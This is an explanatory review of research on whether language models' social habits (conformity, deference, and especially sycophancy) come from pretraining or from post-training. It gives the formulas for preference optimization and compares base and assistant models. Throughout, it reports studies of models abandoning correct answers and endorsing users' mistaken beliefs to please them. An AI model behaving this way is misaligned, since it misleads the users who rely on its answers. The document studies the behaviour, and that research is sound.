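# Pretraining and post-training as sources of social heuristics in language models

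## Social heuristics and the stages of training a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. When a prompt contains other people's answers, an existing arrangement or another player's last move, the models often respond as people do. They side with the majority, leave the preselected option in place, and cooperate with a partner until the partner stops cooperating. Developers train a model in stages. The first stage uses text that people wrote for other purposes, mostly web pages, and the later stages use material that developers choose to turn the model into an assistant. A habit could come from either source, and researchers disagree about which. The habit they have studied most is agreeing with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages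 in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that variously place its origin in the first, second or third stage.

### Four rules for acting among others

Gigerenzer (2010) defines a heuristic in *Moral Satisficing* as a mental process that ignores some of the available information and does not try to compute the best option. A social heuristic is a simple rule of this kind for acting among other people. Gigerenzer argues that much moral behavior rests on such rules and that the same rules also guide choices nobody sees as moral ones. Gigerenzer (2023) makes the same case for moral intuitions.

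One social heuristic is to do what most of one's peers do. American teenagers who publicly pledged to abstain from sex before marriage were just as likely to have it as teenagers who had not, which Gigerenzer attributes to their copying their friends regardless of the pledge. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, six to eight confederates of the experimenter gave a wrong answer about which of three lines matched a fourth, and the one real participant also answered wrongly in 36.8% of such trials. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern with five confederates and reported an error rate of 33% in *The power of social influence*.

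Default acceptance means keeping an option because it is already in place. In the figures Gigerenzer uses, about 12% of Germans were potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of the French and Austrians. Under German law, people are donors only if they sign up, while under French and Austrian law they are donors unless they opt out. Opinion explains little of the gap, since 69% of Danes said in a survey that they would donate, but only about 4% of Danes were potential donors. An online experiment asked Americans to imagine moving to a new state. More than 80% ended up as donors when donation was the default and about half as many when it was not, although switching took no effort.

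The tit-for-tat rule can produce both cooperation and retaliation. A person following it is kind at the first encounter, then remembers only the other person's last act and copies it. Gigerenzer's example of cooperation is a married couple who both start out kind and then return each other's behavior, possibly for decades. His example of retaliation is the vendetta, where each side justifies its attack as a fair response to the latest one. A more forgiving version, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two offences in a row.

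Researchers usually study these two habits in games with points. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a public-goods game in which each player either keeps a sum or puts it into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. With three players and a multiplier of 2.2, a contribution of one point returns 0.73 points to every player, so the contributor loses 0.27 points and the other two gain 0.73 each. Everyone does better if all contribute than if none do, but each player gains by holding back while the others contribute. Human groups often contribute at first and then give less over successive rounds, partly because people tend to give a little less than the others gave.

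Applied to a language model, "heuristic" describes a regularity in what the model writes, without implying any particular mental process behind it. A single answer doesn't reveal the heuristic, because the same heuristic can produce different behavior in different settings. Following the default makes people organ donors in Vienna but not in Berlin, and tit-for-tat produces kindness or nastiness depending on the partner. A researcher therefore has to vary the setting and see whether the model's answers change.

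Conformity means moving toward an answer because several others have given it. Deference means moving toward a claim because someone in the prompt states it, and capitulation means giving up an answer already stated because the user objects. Sycophancy is the wider term for sacrificing accuracy to agree with users.

### From web text to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next tokens more probable. Most of the text comes from the public web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85.3% of Dolma, the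 three-trillion-token collection behind the first OLMo models, comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. The rest comes from sources such as code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias. Such text is full of people agreeing with one another, keeping to the usual option and paying each other back, so pretraining is a plausible source of social habits.

Pretraining produces a base model. Given the words "The study found that", it might assign 8% probability to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. Many developers finish pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses a smaller, higher-quality mix of data. That mix sometimes includes instructions with their answers, so a model released as "base" may already have had some training as an assistant.

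Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but now from prompts paired with the answers it should give. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers; later systems often use millions, many of them generated by other models. Preference optimization uses comparisons, in which human annotators or another AI system judge which of several answers to a prompt are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

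Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks often comes last. The model is trained on problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result, and the reward depends on passing the check. People's preferences don't affect the reward, at least not directly. Developers order and mix the stages differently, and some leave a stage out.

### One prompt in two models

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted Asch's experiment to text. Their prompt describes an experiment with a certain number of participants and contains a question, each earlier participant's answer, and a statement that it is now the model's turn. Their example question is which college in Cambridge is the oldest. Five participants might answer King's College, although the right answer is Peterhouse.

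A base model treats this exchange as an unfinished transcript. Pretraining text about Cambridge makes "Peterhouse" a probable continuation. The earlier answers make another "King's College" probable, partly because people in groups tend to agree and partly because lists and logs often contain repeated lines, so five identical lines raise the odds of a sixth regardless of who wrote them. After producing an answer, the model may continue with the organizer's next question because it has not been trained to stop at the end of its own turn.

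An assistant receives the same words inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the reply starts. SFT has made the model more likely to address the question, often in a full sentence with a reason. Preference optimization has then made "Peterhouse" more probable if the judges rewarded corrections, or "King's College" if they rewarded agreeable replies.

The base model and the assistant may well both output "King's College". Nobody can tell from these outputs alone whether the assistant inherited the habit from its base model or learned it during post-training.

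### Inherited, amplified, created

A habit is usually called inherited if the base model already shows it, amplified if later training strengthens it, and created if it first appears in later training. Each label implies a claim about a different training run, which may never have taken place. Calling conformity inherited implies that the same base model would still have become a conforming assistant after some other reasonable post-training. Calling it created implies that it would be missing without the later training, or with different examples in it, and calling it amplified implies that it would be present but weaker.

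The obvious evidence for where a social heuristic comes from is a lineage, the sequence of checkpoints (saved copies) that leads from one base model to one released model. Measuring every checkpoint shows when a heuristic changed, but not quite why. For example, if a model follows the majority on 30 questions out of 100 both before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the heuristic may have survived, or the fine-tuning examples may have overwritten it and taught a similar one.

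Comparing models that developers have post-trained in different ways from the same base is more informative. For example, Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 both have versions built on Llama 3.1 8B. Any difference in such models' habits must come at least partly from post-training. A shared habit suggests that the base model is the source, but this evidence is weaker because most post-training recipes draw on similar data and could all teach the same habit. Giving several base models identical post-training partly resolves this ambiguity, but it costs more because researchers have to do the training themselves.

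### Whether, how much and on which occasions

Studies that report one number for a habit often merge three separate questions.

Testing whether a model has the habit at all requires a comparison with a neutral case. Zhu and colleagues first let the model answer alone and, for factual questions, kept only those it got right. They also ran a version in which the earlier participants gave random answers, leaving no majority to follow. If accuracy falls there too, the cause is the crowded prompt rather than conformity. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, show how much such a control can matter. They wrote a verdict into the assistant's turn and then had the user either object or make an idle remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, one model reversed the verdict 46% of the time after the idle remark. Without that condition, a reader would have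 mistaken much of the model's instability for capitulation.

Strength is harder than it looks, because the share of changed answers depends on two things at once. Yao and colleagues separate them. The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one before anyone suggests it, in log-probability:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead, and the answer can flip to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 1.5 on each of two models. A model that gave its own answer 90% and the rival 5% starts with a lead of 2.9 and still prefers its own answer afterwards, by about four to one. A model that started at 60% and 30% has a lead of only 0.7 and changes its answer. If post-training makes a model more confident in all its answers, it will therefore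 change fewer of them, even when suggestions have the same push as before.

The third question is when a model applies a heuristic. Two models can each yield on 30 out of 100 questions without sharing any of those 30. Huang and Cai call the average the amount of yielding and the pattern over individual questions the item map, and they measure the two separately. A model can inherit its average from an earlier stage of training and still have a new item map. In games, when a model applies a heuristic may depend on a feature of the situation, such as how many past rounds the player can see.

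### The trouble with testing a base model

Every claim about inheritance depends on measurements of base models, which are hard to test because they continue text instead of answering. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that base models often went on to invent their own questions, and filtered out these outputs by searching for strings such as "Question:". The filter is sensible, but it leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of answers from the base model to compare with a nearly complete set from the models trained from it. In the two-turn part of the study by Yao and colleagues, one base model stopped answering with a letter at all and had to be excluded from the comparison.

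Prompt format also complicates comparisons between base models and assistants. Chat templates contain markers that may be rare in a base model's training data, while a bare question-and-answer layout is unlike the format assistants are trained on. Researchers can give each model the layout that suits it, but then the models receive different prompts, and using one layout for all of them puts some at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint in both layouts. Huang and Cai used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which any model can process, and flagged checkpoints that failed a screen of questions with known answers.

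A weak model may also choose an option by its label. If it answers "A" to every question, it will seem to conform when the majority says A and to be independent when the majority says B. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a social effect by rotating the options so that the right answer falls on each letter equally often, or by averaging over both orders of a two-way choice.

Researchers must also decide how to record the answer. One method is to stop the prompt just before the answer and compare the probabilities of the permitted letters as the next token. This gives a graded result, which can reveal a change even when the model's choice stays the same, and nobody has to interpret prose. However, it also extracts an answer from a model that might never have given one. Yao and colleagues checked for this by letting each model continue writing. The written letter matched the most probable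 one in at least 98.5% of cases, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. This check covers only the first letter, and a model that reasons for a page before answering could reach a different answer.

In the other method, the model writes freely and a second model judges the text. Yang and colleagues used judges from OpenAI's GPT series. Free text is closer to what users see, and some behavior, such as flattering advice, can't be measured from a single answer letter. But the judge's own biases affect the score, and judges are least dependable on rambling replies from base models. Two studies can therefore get different results for the same checkpoint even if neither contains an error.

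### Which models allow the comparison

In Barolo's classification, the developers of proprietary models disclose little about their training data. Anyone can run open-weight models such as Llama, and often their base versions too, but their developers don't release the training data. A few projects also release the data, the code and the checkpoints between training stages. The best known is OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Yang and colleagues add Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Most of the evidence on where models' habits come from is based on these fully open models, because they are the only ones that outsiders can measure at each stage and then compare with the training data. Tülu 3 is a partial exception because its post-training data are public, but it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text is not.

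The models studied are small, mostly between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, with occasional checks at 70 billion. Outsiders cannot test the closed frontier models of 2026 in this way because their makers give access only to the finished assistant, not to the base model or the stages in between. Huang and Cai test eleven such models in a companion paper, which varies the wording of the user's pressure but cannot follow the models through training.

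## What each training objective should do to a social habit

Each stage of training optimizes a different objective, and the optimum suggests how that stage should affect a habit such as following the majority. Pretraining should reproduce the mix of behavior in human text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should move the model toward its demonstrators' behavior, and preference optimization should make existing behaviors more or less frequent depending on how the judges rate them. These predictions assume ideal training with unlimited data, so real training runs can depart from them.

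### Next-token training reproduces a mix

In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in text of a certain kind, people who face a wrong majority go along with it 37 times in 100. A model that gives conforming a probability p then has an average penalty of

−0.37 log p − 0.63 log(1 − p)

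The average penalty is 1.49 at p = 0.9 and 0.69 at p = 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.66, when p = 0.37, so the best model matches the human rate. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives the general version, in which the average penalty has two parts. The first is the unpredictability of the human choices, which no model can reduce. The second is the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's, which measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are identical.

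The rate to match depends on the context. In Fan's idealization, the best predictor uses the prompt as evidence about what kind of source produced it, and averages over the possible sources, weighting each by how likely it was to produce that prompt. This alone can produce conformity. Suppose training text comes from two equally common kinds of group. In one, members answer independently, and each gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time. In the other, the first member does the same, but each later member repeats the previous answer 90% of the time. After one wrong answer, the two kinds are still equally likely, and the best estimate of the chance that the next person repeats it is 50%. After two wrong answers, the copying group is nine times as likely as the other, and the estimate rises to 82%. After five, it is 90%. A base model should therefore conform more as the majority grows,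 because a longer run of identical answers is better evidence of copying.

Text is an imperfect record of how people behave. People probably write about feuds and famous experiments more readily than about uneventful cooperation, so a base model that retaliates more often than people do could still be accurately reproducing its training text.

### Fine-tuning moves toward the demonstrators

SFT applies the same penalty as pretraining to different text, so it trains the model to match the demonstrators instead of the general public. If the example prompts contain false beliefs and the demonstrators endorse them 5% of the time, the penalty is lowest when the model does the same, whatever the base model's rate was. A model that starts at 60% and one that starts at 10% are both trained toward 5%, and they end up different only if training stops early or the examples don't fully determine the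 behavior.

Instruction datasets contain many requests for recipes and code, but probably few situations where a group of participants agrees on the wrong college or a public-goods game reaches its tenth round. In such situations the penalty does not constrain the model directly, and the model's behavior depends on how training on other prompts carries over. The theory doesn't predict whether demonstrators who do whatever the user asks would teach the model a general habit of going along, or teach it to answer from knowledge and ignore the other participants.

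Research suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) will make a model's conduct more uniform. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues) finds that SFT draws models toward fine-tuning data that varies less than pretraining text, and that this effect grows with model size. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work that also identifies SFT as a major stage at which models lose diversity. A base model that conforms on 40% of its attempts at one question might, after SFT, conform on nearly all of them or nearly none.

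### Preference optimization multiplies the odds

Preference optimization starts from an existing model, usually the one that SFT produced, and looks for a new model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

The reward is a score for how much the judges would like an answer. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the old model, and β sets its size. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one and gives the reward less influence.

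The optimum follows in a few steps. Write p₀ for the old probability of an answer and p for the new one. Moving a little probability onto an answer changes the objective at the rate

reward − β × (log(p / p₀) + 1)

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the result. So reward − β log(p / p₀) is a constant, and solving for p gives

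p = p₀ × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same distribution.

When an answer either conforms or doesn't, and all answers of each type earn the same reward, Z cancels and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

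new odds = old odds × exp(reward advantage / β)

Suppose a model conforms 40% of the time and conforming answers have a reward advantage of β. Multiplying the original odds of 0.67 (40 to 60) by e, about 2.72, gives 1.81, or a frequency of 64%. The same advantage raises a habit that occurs 1% of the time to only 2.7%. Raising that habit to 50% means multiplying its odds by 99, which takes an advantage of about 4.6β.

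| Frequency before | Advantage of β | Advantage of 2β | Advantage of 4.6β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 92% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.0% |

Yao and colleagues measure how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one. On a logarithmic scale, this lead shrinks by the suggested answer's reward advantage divided by β.

### Amplification and creation differ in degree

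The formula changes common and rare habits in the same way. If conforming goes from 40% to 64%, an observer will call it amplified. If it goes from 1% to 50%, the observer will probably call it created, because a test of 30 questions would most likely have found no trace of it in the earlier model. Under the formula, the second change only requires a larger reward advantage relative to β. The only habits it cannot produce are those with a starting probability of exactly zero, and language models give almost every continuation some small probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the old model supports.

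In practice, rarity matters more than the formula implies. Reinforcement learning scores only answers the model generates, so an answer it produces once in a million attempts may never be scored. Repeated training, however, can make a rare habit common. Some developers train in rounds and measure the KL penalty from the latest model each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, k such rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. With a reward advantage of β per round, a habit at 1% would rise to 2.7%, 6.9%, 17%, 36% and then 60%. Someone who compared only the first and last models might conclude that training had created the habit, even though each round amplified it only modestly.

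If two kinds of conduct earn equal rewards, training leaves their relative odds unchanged (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*). Reducing β doesn't help the rarer one. This applies to rewards for correct solutions as well as to human preferences. If a mathematics problem has no social content, the reward doesn't directly make the model more or less conformist.

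Judges may seldom be indifferent, though, even between equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favor familiar-sounding text, and model this as a bonus of α times the log-probability of the answer under a base model. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, using 6,874 pairs from a public dataset in which both answers had the same correctness rating. Adding the bonus to the formula raises every old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If that power is 2, a choice between two single-letter answers at 60% and 40% becomes 69% and 31%. Training could thus strengthen a majority habit of the base model at the expense of a minority one, even though no judge had any opinion about conformity. The effect is harder to predict with free text, because the bonus applies to each wording separately and one kind of conduct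 may have many more wordings than another.

A real model may be unable to reach the target the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, when β is small, optimization can concentrate the model on fewer and fewer acceptable answers instead of preserving the old model's spread. A habit might then become nearly universal, or disappear, even if the reward advantage is too small to explain the change.

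### When preference training increases agreement

Answers that agree with a user don't all earn the same reward, since some are better written than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the calculation to this case. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that don't. Let s be the old model's share of agreeing answers. Let A be the average of exp(reward / β) over its agreeing answers, and C the average over the rest. Then

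change in s = s(1 − s)(A − C) / Z

and agreement increases exactly when A is greater than C. (In their notation β stands for the inverse quantity, so a larger β means stronger optimization.) The factor s(1 − s) is largest at 50% and almost vanishes when the old model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, so training should change the model most on questions where it wavers.

When β is large, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, but when β is small, rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the outcome. Suppose the model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer earns 1 point, while nine in ten corrections earn nothing and the tenth earns 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. At β = 10, agreement's share of answers rises slightly, to 51%. At β = 1, it falls to 15% because the high-scoring corrections become much more common. Two developers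 who use the same judges but different values of β could therefore move the same habit in opposite directions.

Shapira and colleagues then explain the difference in reward by how judges choose between answers. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the log-odds of a judge choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their rewards. If that assumption holds, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds of judges choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This average can be negative even if judges choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. For example, they might choose it 60% of the time in 85% of the pairs, and only 5% of the time in the rest, where it is obviously false. Agreement would win 52% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds would be about −0.1, and weak optimization would make the model less agreeable.

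The proof assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. If the judges' choices don't fit the assumed form, a preference for agreement still produces a reward gap if that preference is large compared with the reward model's error. The "old model" in the formula is the model that preference training starts from, normally the SFT model, so the theorem cannot show whether the agreement that this training amplifies came from pretraining or from the demonstrations.

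Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement. They scored 128 answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user leaned toward a mistake or challenged the model's answer. The same model wrote all the answers, half under instructions to support the user and half under instructions to correct errors. Three public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, so part of the gap could reflect tone.

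They tested the predicted direction by best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement increased on prompts where the reward gap favored agreement and decreased on the others. This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, although the answers came from different generators. They also compared an SFT model with a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the RLHF version was more sycophantic. That result fits the theory, but it covers only one pair of models. The paper proposes adding a penalty on agreement to the reward but doesn't test it.

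### What judges preferred in 2023

The theory leaves open whether human judges favor agreement. The best-known evidence, now historical, comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied the preference data and assistants of that time. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in terms of 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the human judge had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

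A 56% chance of winning, six points above even, can change a habit a little or a lot, depending on β. It corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.24, which would raise a habit from 40% to 46% with β = 1 and to 88% with β = 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model (or reward model) behind Anthropic's Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies to a user who held each one. The preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human judges without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, since each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

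When Sharma and colleagues optimized against this preference model, best-of-N selection reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. A reward gap that favors agreement on some prompts and correction on others would produce this mixture. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and they inferred that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed.

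It is less certain why judges would reward agreement with a mistake. They may find a supportive reply more pleasant, or they may share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The crowd-workers in the 2023 experiment judged answers to prompts they had not written. When a language model is the judge, its biases replace the human ones.

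### Bringing out old conduct or installing new conduct

Researchers who expect habits to come from pretraining can appeal to the superficial alignment hypothesis. As Zhou and colleagues first stated it in 2023, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) identify three arguments for it: about a thousand examples can turn a base model into a capable assistant, updating less than 1% of the parameters can be enough, and sometimes a well-designed prompt works with no training at all.

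One way to test the hypothesis is to ask how short a program can be if it has access to the model and must reach a given score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or parameter changes, and its length in bits measures how much information the base model was missing. On grade-school mathematics, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's score to 72.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score before post-training, but afterwards anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. This suggests that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach, although the developers had also included training material for this test in post-training.

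Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis reply that models keep improving with more fine-tuning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising with the number of examples, and that suitable post-training helped models use new knowledge. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, found that changing only a model's output layer was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but fell short on mathematics and factual questions. Refusing a harmful request is more like a social habit than solving an equation is, so their result gives the hypothesis some support for social habits.

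Most of this evidence is about ability, but a social heuristic is a tendency. A base model trained on stories of both vendettas and forgiveness can continue either kind. The dispute is over how often and when the assistant retaliates, and post-training could determine both without teaching the model anything new. In one example, *BA-DPO* (2026) started with a model that signed its answers equally often with names from different social groups, and simulated 60 annotators biased toward some of the names. In every setting tested, DPO gave the model the annotators' bias among kinds of signature it could already produce.

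The two views differ mainly in their predictions about how often and when a model will show a social heuristic. If post-training only brings out behavior learned in pretraining, a short prompt should make a base model conform about as often as its assistant, and on the same questions. Assistants built from one base model should resemble each other even when their developers used different post-training data, and differences between base models should persist after identical post-training. If post-training creates the behavior, how often the assistant conforms should depend on the demonstrations and the judges' preferences, and replacing either should change the habit even when the base model stays the same.

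Reweighting is compatible with both outcomes, but it also implies narrower predictions. If judges reward agreement about equally across questions, preference training should add roughly the same amount to the log-odds of agreeing on each one. Ranking the questions by how readily the model agrees should then give about the same order before and after preference training, and a very different order would be evidence against simple amplification. Where the reward favors correction, agreement should decline. Judges presumably see few default options or repeated games, so preference training should leave habits in those settings roughly as they were after SFT. A large change would mean that rewards for other behavior had affected these habits too.

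## Conformity and deference before and after post-training

The most direct way to learn how post-training changes a social habit is to give the same test to a base model and to the assistant made from it. Several research groups have done this for conformity and deference, but their main results conflict. Three groups found that assistants mostly change their answers less often than base models do, while a fourth found that most base models hardly ever change their answers and that assistants often do. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers counted and in how well the base models could do the test.

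### Assistants conform less than their base models

Zhu and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B with their instruction-tuned versions, meaning the released assistants after all post-training. Each model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after one to nine earlier participants had all given the same wrong answer. The researchers measured how often the model repeated that answer. In all four families, the assistant repeated it less often than the base model. The drop was large for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models already conformed little.

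A test with a single speaker gave a similar result. When the user stated a wrong answer to a trivia question, the base version of Llama 3 8B adopted it 63% of the time, and the assistant version adopted it 25% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues found that, when answering alone, models had been clearly more confident on the questions where they never followed the majority, however large, than on those where they followed it at least once. Llama 3 8B Instruct also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across the 57 subjects.

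The comparison has some weaknesses. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly on its own, so a base model and its assistant did not face quite the same questions. The control in which participants give random answers is reported only for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A base model that loses track of a long transcript will give some wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the majority, and a few of those will match the majority's answer by chance. Even if the drop is entirely real, it doesn't show that assistants are less open to influence.

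### Firmness and influence

A conformity rate combines two quantities that Yao and colleagues measure separately. One is the gap, which is the lead that a model's own answer starts with, and the other is how strongly a suggestion pushes against that answer. They count a flip when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer. Both quantities are measured in log-odds, and each unit changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

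Suppose a base model and the assistant trained from it both answer five two-option questions correctly, and a user then suggests the wrong option for each. The suggestion has a push of 1.8 on the base model and 3 on the assistant.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's lead | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After a push of 1.8 | −1.3 (flip) | −0.8 (flip) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
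| Assistant's lead | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| After a push of 3 | −1 (flip) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The suggestion moves the assistant further than the base model on every question, but it changes the base model's answer on two questions and the assistant's on only one. Someone who looked only at the changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less deferential.

Flips become rarer only when leads grow by a larger factor than pushes, as they do in the table. A general sharpening of the probabilities would not have this effect. If post-training had tripled all of the base model's leads and pushes, the same two questions would still flip.

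Real models behave much like the ones in the example. In the lineages that Yao and colleagues measured, post-training multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the runner-up by 2 to 20. Little of this came from better knowledge. On MMLU, accuracy rose only from 56% to 57% in OLMo-2 and from 64% to 67% in Llama 3.1, while the released assistants typically gave their own answers a probability of 89% or more. When a user wrote "I think the answer is B", the assistants changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard.

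De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a much wider range of models. They tested 56 checkpoints from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on two-option questions under 13 kinds of social pressure or framing. They compared 23 base models with their assistants on the same items, using only those where both versions preferred the right answer before any pressure. Under pressure, the base models switched to the wrong answer on 23.3% of these items and the assistants on 16.3%. The right answer's median lead was 10.75 units larger in the assistants, but pressure also moved them further, by a median of 2.67 units.

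The extra push doesn't necessarily mean that assistants are more impressionable, because their leads also vary 3.9 times as much from item to item. De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each model's pushes and leads by the spread of its own leads. On that scale, post-training still clearly increased the models' leads for the truth, but it had no reliable effect on the push.

The paired comparison is limited to 87 distinct questions, and the benefit of post-training depends on model size. When each model faced the pressure that worked best on it, the assistant was more robust than the base model in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B. Post-training added little to the lead in the smallest models and made those models more sensitive to pressure.

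Firmness alone can therefore explain the drop that Zhu and colleagues found. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, a size at which assistants usually flip less, and the models conformed mainly on questions where they had been unsure. But the result fits equally well with assistants that discount the majority, because nobody measured the push of the earlier answers. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare a base model and its assistant on questions where both start with the same lead.

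A larger lead makes both right and wrong answers harder to change, so a firm assistant may ignore a user who is trying to correct it. An assistant can score well on a test of resistance to false suggestions just because it is overconfident.

### Base models already rank sources

If pretraining teaches a model to treat other people's statements as evidence, a base model should give more weight to some speakers than to others. Yao and colleagues tested this on 13 checkpoints from five lineages, using four multiple-choice datasets. The checkpoints included the base and final versions of OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, as well as Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base. For OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, they also tested the intermediate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

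Each question came after one of 40 sentences that named an option. The sentences varied in who was speaking, how reliable the speaker was, and how strongly the speaker put the claim. Ranking the sentences by how far they moved a model toward the named option, on average, shows whom the model defers to most. For example, "I insist the answer is B" usually moved a model more than a professor's statement did. The professor's statement moved it more than one from a stranger whom the prompt described as nearly always wrong.

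They then checked whether ten comparisons of this kind went the same way in a base model and its final assistant. Across five pairs of models and four datasets, the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. This is strong evidence that the broad ranking comes from pretraining, though it is less striking than it looks. Several comparisons were between a real claim and a sentence that merely mentions an option, and that difference is easy to preserve. Two of the five assistants share a base model. Post-training also reordered sentences in the middle of the ranking.

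The ranking doesn't simply follow reliability either. A user who insisted had more influence than a professor who insisted, and a professor who "said" the answer was B had more influence than one who "insisted" on it. The ranking also depends somewhat on format. When the researchers labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" in the prompt for the OLMo-2 base model, the professor had more influence than the user, the reverse of their order in the plain layout.

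Much of the push had nothing to do with a speaker's authority. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it still made B more probable. Its push was between half as large and as large as the push from the professor's statement, and between a third and three quarters as large as the push from the user's insistence. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion added only about one unit to the effect of mentioning B, and the unreliable stranger's statement added almost nothing.

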